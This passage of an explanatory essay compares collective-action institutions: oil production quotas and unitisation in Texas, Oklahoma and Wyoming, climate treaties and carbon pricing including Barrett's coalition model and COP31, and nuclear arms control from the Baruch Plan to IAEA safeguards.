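The Act combined state and federal control, with Texas still setting the quotas and the federal government policing the state line. This division may have made federal help easier to accept for Texans, who had resisted federal control of production. An earlier bill would have let the Secretary of the Interior set output and prices nationwide. Libecap and Wiggins find that output limits in East Texas had worked only during the military occupation of 1931 and under the federal controls of 1933.

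### Quotas that rewarded extra wells

Each well in East Texas had its own quota, so a producer could raise his total allowance by drilling another. This encouraged extra investment, unlike an individual fishing quota, which removes the reason to buy a bigger engine. Companies drilled an average of 110 wells a week for the next year and a half. To hold total output down, the Commission cut the allowance from 225 barrels per well to 37 by December 1932. Texas law gave wells that needed pumps a special allowance of 40 barrels, so companies spent $3,500 a well on pumps for oil that would have flowed by itself.

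A congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas, which cost $26,000 each, or about $600 million in total. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

Libecap and Wiggins explain these quotas as a concession to win small companies' support. A company with a few acres gets much of its oil from under its neighbours' land, and it would lose that advantage under a quota based on acreage. Small companies held 85% of the East Texas leases, and many defied even the quotas that favoured them.

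### Why a few large companies agreed more easily

As in a fishery, a company with a small share of a field bears little of the damage it causes, so large companies have more reason to limit their pumping. But they also need to stop small companies from taking the oil they leave in the ground.

To compare the five fields, Libecap and Wiggins convert each field's mix of companies into an equivalent number of equal-sized ones. If the companies' shares of the wells are s₁, s₂ and so on, this number is 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …). For two companies with half the wells each, it is 2. At Yates, in Texas, six companies had completed wells, but one owned 71% of the wells, so the equivalent number was only 1.9.

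| Field | Equivalent number of companies | Private agreement | What limited output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | The companies' agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | The agreement at first, then state rules |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | State rules |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | State rules |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Troops, later federal controls |

Five fields are too few to establish a precise threshold. But drilling costs do not explain the pattern, since wells were cheap at both Yates and East Texas. The size of the field does not explain it either.

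The Yates companies first set quotas per well, noticed that these encouraged drilling, and switched to quotas based on acreage. They hired an umpire to check compliance and settle disputes, and held output below 150,000 barrels a day, though the wells could have produced far more. They later asked the state to enforce their agreement, mainly because they feared prosecution under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. The state based half of each quota on the number of wells, and companies promptly drilled 51 more.

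### Why owners refused to share a field

Unitisation goes further than quotas, which leave each company operating its own lease. One operator runs the whole field, and the owners share the costs and proceeds by a formula. The operator has no neighbour to race, so it can place wells where they recover the most oil and pump slowly enough to maintain pressure. The trade journal *Oil Weekly* estimated in the 1940s that early unitisation could raise recovery two- to fivefold in fields driven by dissolved gas.

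Yet by 1947 owners had fully unitised only 12 of some 3,000 American fields. Libecap and Wiggins trace most failures to disagreement about what each lease was worth. The owners must fix their shares permanently at the start, because once a single operator changes the flow of oil, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from. Each company knows more about its own lease than its rivals do because it drilled there, but they have little reason to trust its records. In the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

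Suppose a field would earn two companies $10 million in total if they competed and $15 million if they unitised. Before drilling, each expects to earn $5 million by competing, so both would gain from a contract that pays each $7.5 million. After drilling, each has found promising rock on its own side and expects $8 million from competition. Their demands now add up to $16 million, so no division of the $15 million satisfies both. Even a company that privately expects $6 million has a reason to claim $8 million.

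Small companies are more likely to hold out because a company with a single good lease has nothing to offset a poor share, while a company with leases all over a field may lose on one and gain on another. Partial agreements are possible but wasteful. At the Slaughter field in Texas, owners ended up with 28 separate units and drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to inject water and stop oil from crossing. These wells cost over $150 million and weren't needed to produce the oil.

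### Three legal settings

Texas made joining a unit voluntary for every owner. Oklahoma passed a law in 1945 that let owners of 85% of the acreage force the rest to join, and lowered the threshold to 63% in 1951. Both states allowed unitisation only after companies had developed the field, when the companies already knew a good deal about their own leases.

On federal land, companies could form a unit before anyone had found oil, so they agreed on a rule for dividing it before they knew whom the rule would favour. The government normally capped the acreage a company could lease in one state, but unitised leases did not count towards the cap and lasted as long as the unit did. Companies shared exploration costs in proportion to their acreage. Once they found oil, companies with proven land shared the proceeds in the same way, and companies with other leases joined them if drilling proved those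 leases productive.

Libecap and Wiggins calculated how much of each state's oil came from fully unitised fields. Wyoming represents the federal rules because most of its oil land was federal.

| State | When owners could agree | Consent required | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | After development | All who join | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% by acreage, from 1951 | 9% | 24% | 38% |
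| Wyoming | Before drilling | A majority | 58% | 64% | 82% |

Owners find it easier to agree as a field runs dry and less remains in dispute, so Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for depletion and field size. After these adjustments, Wyoming was still 59 percentage points ahead of Texas in 1975, and Oklahoma was 14 points ahead of Texas.

Federal leases in Wyoming were also larger than leases in Texas, and fewer small companies held them. The federal government collected royalties, which gave it a reason to promote efficient production. The best evidence for the effect of timing therefore comes from comparing fields on federal land. In older fields, where companies had drilled before forming a unit, negotiations were slow and often failed, as in Texas, even though companies could get the same exemption from the acreage cap. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, dates from 1917, but its owners did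 not unitise it until 1939.

Oklahoma's majority rule helped where early agreement was no longer possible. In a random sample of 261 unitised fields there, 134 had less than unanimous approval. But compulsion can be unfair to the minority. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2000) argues that in some fields every possible unitisation plan leaves at least one owner worse off than some other arrangement would.

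Texas did not make unitisation compulsory, because the small companies that refused private contracts also lobbied against a law that would force them to join. For 26 years after 1949 they defeated every attempt to pass one. Oklahoma, which did pass a law, had fewer small producers, and its earlier rules on spacing wells and combining small leases had already reduced what they stood to lose. According to Weaver (1986), Texas was the only producing state without such a law by 1985, though she finds that it had still achieved substantial unitisation. Partial units, which the table omits, may partly explain this. The 15 largest produced 26% of Texas's oil by 1971.

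### Conservation or price support?

Production quotas raise prices as well as slowing the loss of pressure, so producers could present a cartel as conservation. Sterling denied in court that his limits were meant to affect prices. Oklahoma's governor, who had sent troops into the state's oil fields two weeks before Sterling did the same in Texas, said they would stay until oil reached a dollar a barrel.

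Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields in four southern states. After 15 years, fields found before regulation produced 8.6% of their peak output, while those found after it produced 73.9%. This is weaker evidence of conservation than it looks, because a quota lowers the peak by design. Output then declines less from that peak even if the field yields no more oil in total.

Texas set its quotas according to forecast demand, and the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* concludes that they kept prices well above the free-market level. Quotas meant to protect a reservoir would have limited pumping to a rate that maintained its pressure, regardless of demand. The Railroad Commission also limited the reward for unitisation, the method that conserved oil best. When unitisation enabled a field to produce more, the Railroad Commission tended to restrict the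 increase, because other fields would have had to cut back.

The quotas probably conserved oil, especially compared with the open race of 1931, but concern about prices seems to have determined how strict they were. Higher prices also help to explain why producers came to support the quotas. In June 1932, 90% of East Texas operators asked the state to restore them. Consumers paid more for oil as a result, and the quotas were never designed to limit emissions from burning it. When oil-exporting countries later founded their own cartel, OPEC, they modeled it on the Texas commission, according to the Handbook of Texas entry *Railroad Commission*.

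## Carbon emissions: binding targets, national pledges and carbon prices

Texas needed the federal government to stop illegal oil at the state line, but countries that want to limit carbon dioxide have no government above them to enforce the limits. The gas warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so a country pays the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. A climate treaty therefore has to give each country a reason to join and comply without an outside enforcer. The economist Scott Barrett calls such treaties self-enforcing, and his *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that they can do little good when many countries share the resource.

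### Why only three countries cut

A simple version of Barrett's model has 100 identical countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 5, and every country, including the one making the cut, gains 2 from each cut. A country acting alone would pay 5 to gain 2, so none cuts. If all 100 cut, each gains 200, pays 5 and ends up with 195.

Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders do nothing. With two members, cutting emissions would earn each 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so they would not cut. With three, it would earn each 1. The table shows what a single country earns depending on whether it joins.

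| Other members | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 99 | 195 | 198 |

If two others have joined, the treaty fails unless the country joins too, so it joins. If three others have joined, they will cut whether or not it joins. By staying out, the country saves the 5 and loses only the 2 that its own cut would have brought it, so it is better off by 3. Every member of a larger treaty has the same incentive to leave, and members leave until three remain. The world then gains 585 in total, 3% of the 19,500 it would gain if every country cut.

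The 99 could threaten to stop cutting if one country left, much as the herders threatened to graze without limit after a single breach. Barrett (1998) rules this out because carrying out the threat would hurt the 99 themselves. Each would still earn 193 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. Diplomats can meet and talk, so he assumes they would agree to continue. Much of the model's pessimistic result depends on this assumption, because a large treaty could hold together if governments believed that one departure would end it.

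The number of members also depends on the problem. In a stable treaty, it is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by the benefit. If a cut cost 50 instead of 5, 26 countries would join, but each would gain only 2 from membership. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), Barrett found that for some problems even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can.

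Trade restrictions can change the result. If members restrict trade with outsiders, and this costs a country that leaves the full treaty more than 3, the country loses more than it gains by leaving, so all 100 stay. The penalty has to grow with the cost of the cuts, and at a cost of 50 it would have to exceed 48.

The effect of the penalty also depends on how many countries impose it. If each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.05, 99 members can lower it by 4.95, which is enough to make joining worthwhile, but ten can lower it by only 0.5. A country then gains by joining only if more than 60 others have joined, so the trade penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

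### Kyoto's binding targets

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad counts 35 countries with targets, which averaged 5% below 1990 emissions. Developing countries had no targets.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose well above its target, and in December 2011 it announced that it was withdrawing. Neither country faced a penalty for staying out or leaving. The remaining countries formally complied, some by buying credits for emissions cuts made elsewhere.

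Countries' compliance with their Kyoto targets is weak evidence that the targets restrained them. Emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had fallen steeply when heavy industry collapsed after 1990, so those countries met their targets without trying. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett considers Kyoto's limits too generous. But he thinks stricter limits alone would have achieved little, because a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

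Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. This penalty did little to deter countries because they could negotiate a looser target for that period, refuse to accept one, or leave the protocol, as Canada did.

### Paris and the gap between pledges and cuts

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Governments report their progress and outside experts review the reports, but the agreement has no penalties for a weak or broken pledge. The designers gave up enforcement to get nearly every country to join, and hoped that publicity and pressure from other countries would lead to larger cuts over time.

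The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges each year with the cuts needed to meet the agreement's temperature goals. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises the latest comparison, published in October. The world emitted an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024. On the most ambitious path UNEP considers possible, emissions would fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If governments fully kept their pledges, emissions would fall 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C under the pledges. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree.

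The 2025 edition had projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming under the pledges, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025). UNEP attributes the worse outlook partly to revised estimates of past emissions and partly to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. This was 70% of the combined increase among countries whose emissions grew, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The American government responded that it "does not endorse or agree with" UNEP's analysis, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

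The withdrawal also distorted one measure of progress. The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations, so any American shortfall no longer counts.

Barrett's model explains why leaving carried little penalty, but it assumes a country's interests are fixed. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, as presidents changed. Such reversals are a further problem for any treaty because other countries have to guess what the next government will do.

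In November 2026, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, their annual climate conference. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that after almost 50 hours of extra talks, they failed to reach the consensus needed to adopt an overall agreement, the proposed Antalya Pact. They disagreed mainly over whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing them out, according to Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The European Union and several island states refused to accept a text without such a mention. The United States did not attend.

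COP31 still produced agreements on climate finance and on rules for international carbon markets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But talks on the programme meant to speed up emission cuts ended without a decision. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) cites the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, as saying that Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to the draft. A consensus rule lets each country refuse obligations it dislikes, but it also lets any country stop the others from reaching an agreement.

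These results show that the pledges are inadequate, but they cannot establish whether the Paris Agreement has reduced emissions, because nobody can observe what countries would have emitted without it. UNEP reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast since 2015 as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast. The agreement may have helped by showing investors where policy was heading. But solar panels also became much cheaper, and countries would have bought many of them without a treaty.

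### Does fear of catastrophe help?

Countries might cooperate without penalties if they feared crossing a dangerous threshold, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on chips, which stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A separate €20 ensured that nobody ended up in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but neither statement was binding.

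If all ten students buy 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends up with €12.50. A student who buys none while the others buy 15 saves the €6 but triggers the catastrophe, and ends up with €2.75. A student therefore loses money by free riding when everyone else contributes their share.

In half of the groups, the students did not know the threshold when they bought their chips. A spinning wheel set it afterwards, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment included, an expensive chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for it, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

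| | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 20 |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 18 | 0 |
| Average chips bought per group | 151–156 | 77–80 |

In each of the two failures with a known threshold, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 16 groups bought too few chips to have any chance. The other four reduced the risk to between 80% and 93%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. The 20 groups with an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of about 167 chips, higher than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought less than half as many as they proposed. Over three quarters of the students bought fewer than they had pledged.

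Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, and found that this did not reduce cooperation. Scientists' uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be therefore does not undermine cooperation, but uncertainty about where it begins can. In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they found that groups still cooperated if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

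Ten students with equal budgets are a poor stand-in for nearly 200 countries that differ in wealth, past emissions and exposure to climate damage. The students also played only once, so they could not punish each other later. Still, the pattern of ambitious targets, smaller pledges and even smaller cuts resembles what has happened under the Paris Agreement. No government believed that catastrophe would begin at exactly 1.5°C, so that limit did not work like the known threshold in the laboratory. An uncertain threshold does seem better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that groups cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than under gradual damage alone.

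Since scientists are unlikely to locate the real thresholds precisely, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives in other ways. One is a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Their example is MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil pollution from tankers. A shipowner whose tanker meets a widely adopted standard can use more ports, so each country that adopts it gives the others more reason to follow. They also cite the trade restrictions used to protect the ozone layer.

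### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to a binding schedule for reducing CFCs, and later tightened it into a ban. Every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries outside it. A fund, added in 1990, paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. As more countries signed, India lost potential customers, and in 1992 it joined in return for help with the cost of switching. By contrast, when India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before the Paris Agreement,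 the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders", Barrett recalls.

In the model, a country joins if the net cost of its cuts, after subtracting its own benefit and any payment it receives, is less than what it would lose in trade by staying out. The fund reduced the net cost, and the trade restrictions increased the loss from staying out.

The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor offer a different explanation in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), emphasising the protocol's technical committees, where engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals worked with officials and scientists. In 1987 nobody knew how some industries would manage without CFCs. Separate committees looked for alternatives for uses such as refrigeration, solvents and fire extinguishers. Governments could tighten the schedule when a committee found a substitute and grant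 exemptions, as they did for asthma inhalers, when it did not. Companies had a reason to help because they faced a ban either way.

In this combined remedy, governments set the limits and threatened penalties, while companies supplied knowledge that the governments lacked. Canada's fisheries department also needed information from fishermen but gave them much less influence over its estimates.

People usually reply that CFCs were an easy case because substitutes were cheap. If a cut in the model cost 1.5 instead of 5, each country would gain by cutting alone and would hardly need a treaty. A few chemical companies also made most of the world's CFCs and could earn money from the replacements. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and many of the companies and states that sell them have nothing equally profitable to sell instead.

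Sabel and Victor's account suggests that substitutes were cheap partly because the committees had searched for them. India's case also suggests that low costs don't explain everything, since India joined only after it faced losing trade and was offered money. But the schedule, trade restrictions, fund and committees all operated together, so the history of one treaty cannot show how much each contributed. Cheap substitutes probably made all four work better, because a smaller penalty or payment is enough to offset a smaller cost.

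Barrett doubts that the same trade restrictions would work for climate change. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to give up only trade in certain chemicals and products, whereas almost every traded good involves carbon emissions. Countries might not believe a threat to restrict so much trade, or might not accept it as legitimate. He proposes separate but linked treaties for individual gases and industries. Governments took a step in this direction in 2016, when they extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), some of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

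### Cap and trade in the European Union

Unlike the world as a whole, the European Union (EU) has an authority that can fine polluters. Since 2005, its Emissions Trading System has capped total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and factories. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* The cap covers about 45% of EU emissions, from more than 12,000 plants in 31 countries. At the end of each year, every plant must hand in one permit for each tonne it has emitted. Plants receive permits free or buy them at auction, and can then trade them.

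Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €10, another would have to spend €50, and a permit costs €30. The first cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare permit, for a gain of €20. The second buys the permit instead of cutting, and saves €20. As with tradable fishing quotas, the trade doesn't change the total. The cut happens where it is cheapest, and the authority doesn't need to know each company's costs.

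A regulator that caps emissions needs to choose the right total. In the first phase of the EU's emissions trading system, permits rose to over €30, then lost half their value in April 2006 when data showed that actual emissions were below the cap. By the end of 2007 they were almost worthless. Canada made a similar mistake in 1991, when it set a cod quota higher than its boats could catch.

Colmer and colleagues used the same design as the study of American catch shares. They matched French manufacturers in the system with similar ones outside it, and compared how emissions changed in the two groups after 2005. Companies in the system reduced their emissions by 14% relative to the others in 2005–07, and by 16% in 2008–12. The researchers detected no loss of output or jobs.

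Companies made large cuts even when permits were cheap. Colmer and colleagues suggest that many invested in equipment that used less energy. Such equipment is expensive to install but continues to save fuel, so a company has no reason to remove it when the permit price falls. Second-phase permits also stayed above €15 while the price of first-phase permits collapsed, so companies could expect emissions to be expensive later.

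These companies might have moved their dirtiest work abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. Colmer and colleagues found no sign of this, since neither the companies' imports nor the carbon content of their inputs increased. However, a French company can sell its spare permits to a plant in another country, which may then emit more. The French cuts therefore reduce total emissions only to the extent that the cap is strict or the permits go unused. Studies of other countries found cuts in Norway, but not in Germany or Lithuania.

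The broadest assessment, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading systems around the world. Each study estimated how far emissions fell below what they would have been without a carbon price.

| | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Average of all schemes | 10.4% |
| Same average, corrected for publication bias | 6.8% |
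| China's regional trial schemes | 13.1% |
| EU Emissions Trading System | 7.3% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | 5.4% |

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals leave out studies that find no effect, which makes the published average too high. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues corrected for it by using only estimates precise enough to detect an effect of the expected size. They judged 46% of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but excluding these hardly changed the average.

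The evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions is therefore fairly strong, but the cuts are small compared with the 45% by 2035 on UNEP's most ambitious path. Most of the prices were low. Higher prices should reduce emissions more, but it is hard to say how much more, because only nine of the studies measured how emissions respond to the level of the price. *Carbon pricing works*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), cautions that the results do not cover the recent sharp rise in carbon prices. The researchers also found no studies of most of the 73 schemes operating in 2023.

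### Border charges and climate clubs

A country that raises its carbon price alone risks losing business to countries without one. To reduce this risk, the EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026 and is roughly what a European factory would have paid for permits to make the same goods. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

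Suppose a foreign steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. If European permits cost €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the steelworks pays no carbon price at home, the importer owes a charge of €140 per tonne of steel. If the exporting country introduces a carbon price of €70, the importer owes nothing and the €140 goes to that country's government instead. The charge gives other governments a reason to adopt a carbon price even without a treaty.

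The incentive is limited to what a country sells to the EU. A government would have to tax all of its country's steel to keep the revenue from the share that goes to Europe, and exporters can send their cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge also does nothing about emissions from foreign cars, homes and power stations that serve local customers. It is better at protecting the European carbon price than at getting other countries to adopt one. That protection may still be needed despite the French evidence against leakage, which comes from years when permits were cheap and manufacturers received most of them free.

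In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger penalty. In his climate club, members adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff applies whatever the goods' carbon content, so a country cannot avoid it by exporting cleaner steel. Nordhaus calculated that small tariffs could hold a large club together when the carbon price was modest. As in Barrett's model, a higher carbon price makes staying out more attractive and requires a larger penalty. Bourany (2024) builds on this design and describes the choices as the club's membership, carbon tax and tariff.

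A general tariff also hurts the members' own consumers and invites retaliation. It would be hard to reconcile with world trade rules. Each member would be tempted to exempt an important trading partner, just as states might leave others to enforce an embargo. The club's tariffs outweigh the cost of joining only once it has enough members, which in the example with 100 equal countries meant more than 60. A few large economies could have the same effect, but the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, is unlikely to be a founder.

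## Nuclear weapons: international control, treaties and deterrence

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. Unlike climate treaties, which leave enforcement to their members, the plan would have had the authority own the dangerous plants itself, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The plan failed. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, although nobody had used one in war since 1945.

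### The Baruch Plan

The proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the experts thought inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one has to guess what its owner intends. If only an international authority may own such plants, any plant owned by a country is a breach, whatever its purpose.

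The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could make weapons material. States could still run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element. The experts hoped this would make the fuel very hard to use in bombs, but other scientists soon called the idea impractical, and it has not worked since. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, none could seize them all and rivals would still balance one another.

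President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch changed it to leave mining and refining to private companies and to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto UN Security Council decisions. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in nuclear matters so that none of the five could block its own punishment.

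The two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. The United States would reduce its arsenal only as each stage of international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before anything else, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch's first stage was a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to keep negotiating.

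Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before any system of checks had been shown to work.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it.

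### Why the plan failed

Some of the blame belongs to the American negotiators. Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Baruch's changes partly to vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report.

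Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because neither government wanted it enough. Many American officials thought they would keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the uranium to catch up soon. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had been committed to building one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The first half of that remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but the second leaves open an assurance game, in which Stalin might have stopped if Truman had. Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that Stalin feared an arms race, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

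Agreeing on how much inspection to allow would have been a further obstacle, even between friendlier governments. Suppose American officials could rule out a secret bomb programme only if inspectors visited at least 60% of Soviet industrial sites, but Soviet officials believed visits to more than 20% would show American bombers where to strike. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Soviet officials also distrusted the proposed inspection agency. In a later UN debate, recorded in a document at the National Library of New Zealand, they described it as a trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority of votes.

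Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes could have produced it alone. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Stalin's attitude may be enough to explain what happened in 1946, but the conflict between inspection and military secrecy has recurred in later negotiations with other leaders, so it is probably the more general lesson. Researchers who apply the case to AI tend to treat it as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

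### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gives a central authority a much smaller role. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. These five also hold the vetoes in the UN Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

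A country without nuclear weapons may accept this unequal deal because it worries more about its neighbours than about the great powers. If it would rather stay without the bomb as long as its neighbours do, it is in an assurance game, and inspections provide the assurance. Argentina and Brazil, which both had ambitious nuclear programmes, are an example. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) recounts that in 1983 their national physics societies jointly asked the two governments to set up mutual controls. In 1991 the governments created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Like the fishermen of Alanya, the two countries leave much of the checking to the people with the most reason to do it carefully.

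### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out the treaty's inspections, known as safeguards:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors examine each plant's design to check the declaration and learn where material could be removed.
3. The plant's operator keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains.
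4. Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material. They leave seals and cameras on anything that should not move between visits.
5. If the accounts and the measurements don't match, the agency asks for an explanation. Its board of governors can refer an unresolved case to the Security Council.

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounts alone may miss such quantities. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%, an operator could remove up to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, and the loss would look like measurement error. The seals and cameras help to detect removals that the accounts miss. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one recent year and worked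 at over 1,400 facilities, which averages about ten days per facility.

Iraq exposed a bigger weakness, which was that the agency checked the country's declarations but had little power to look for what they left out. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the plants Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings on a site the agency already visited. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, under which states disclose more of their nuclear work and let inspectors into undeclared places at short notice. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

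In North Korea the inspectors did catch a false declaration. In 1992 the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused access to two waste sites and in 1993 announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision and later froze its plutonium programme in a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which inspectors had not discovered. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better checking might have revealed the uranium programme sooner, but North Korea was willing to bear any punishment other governments had available.

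### Control through suppliers

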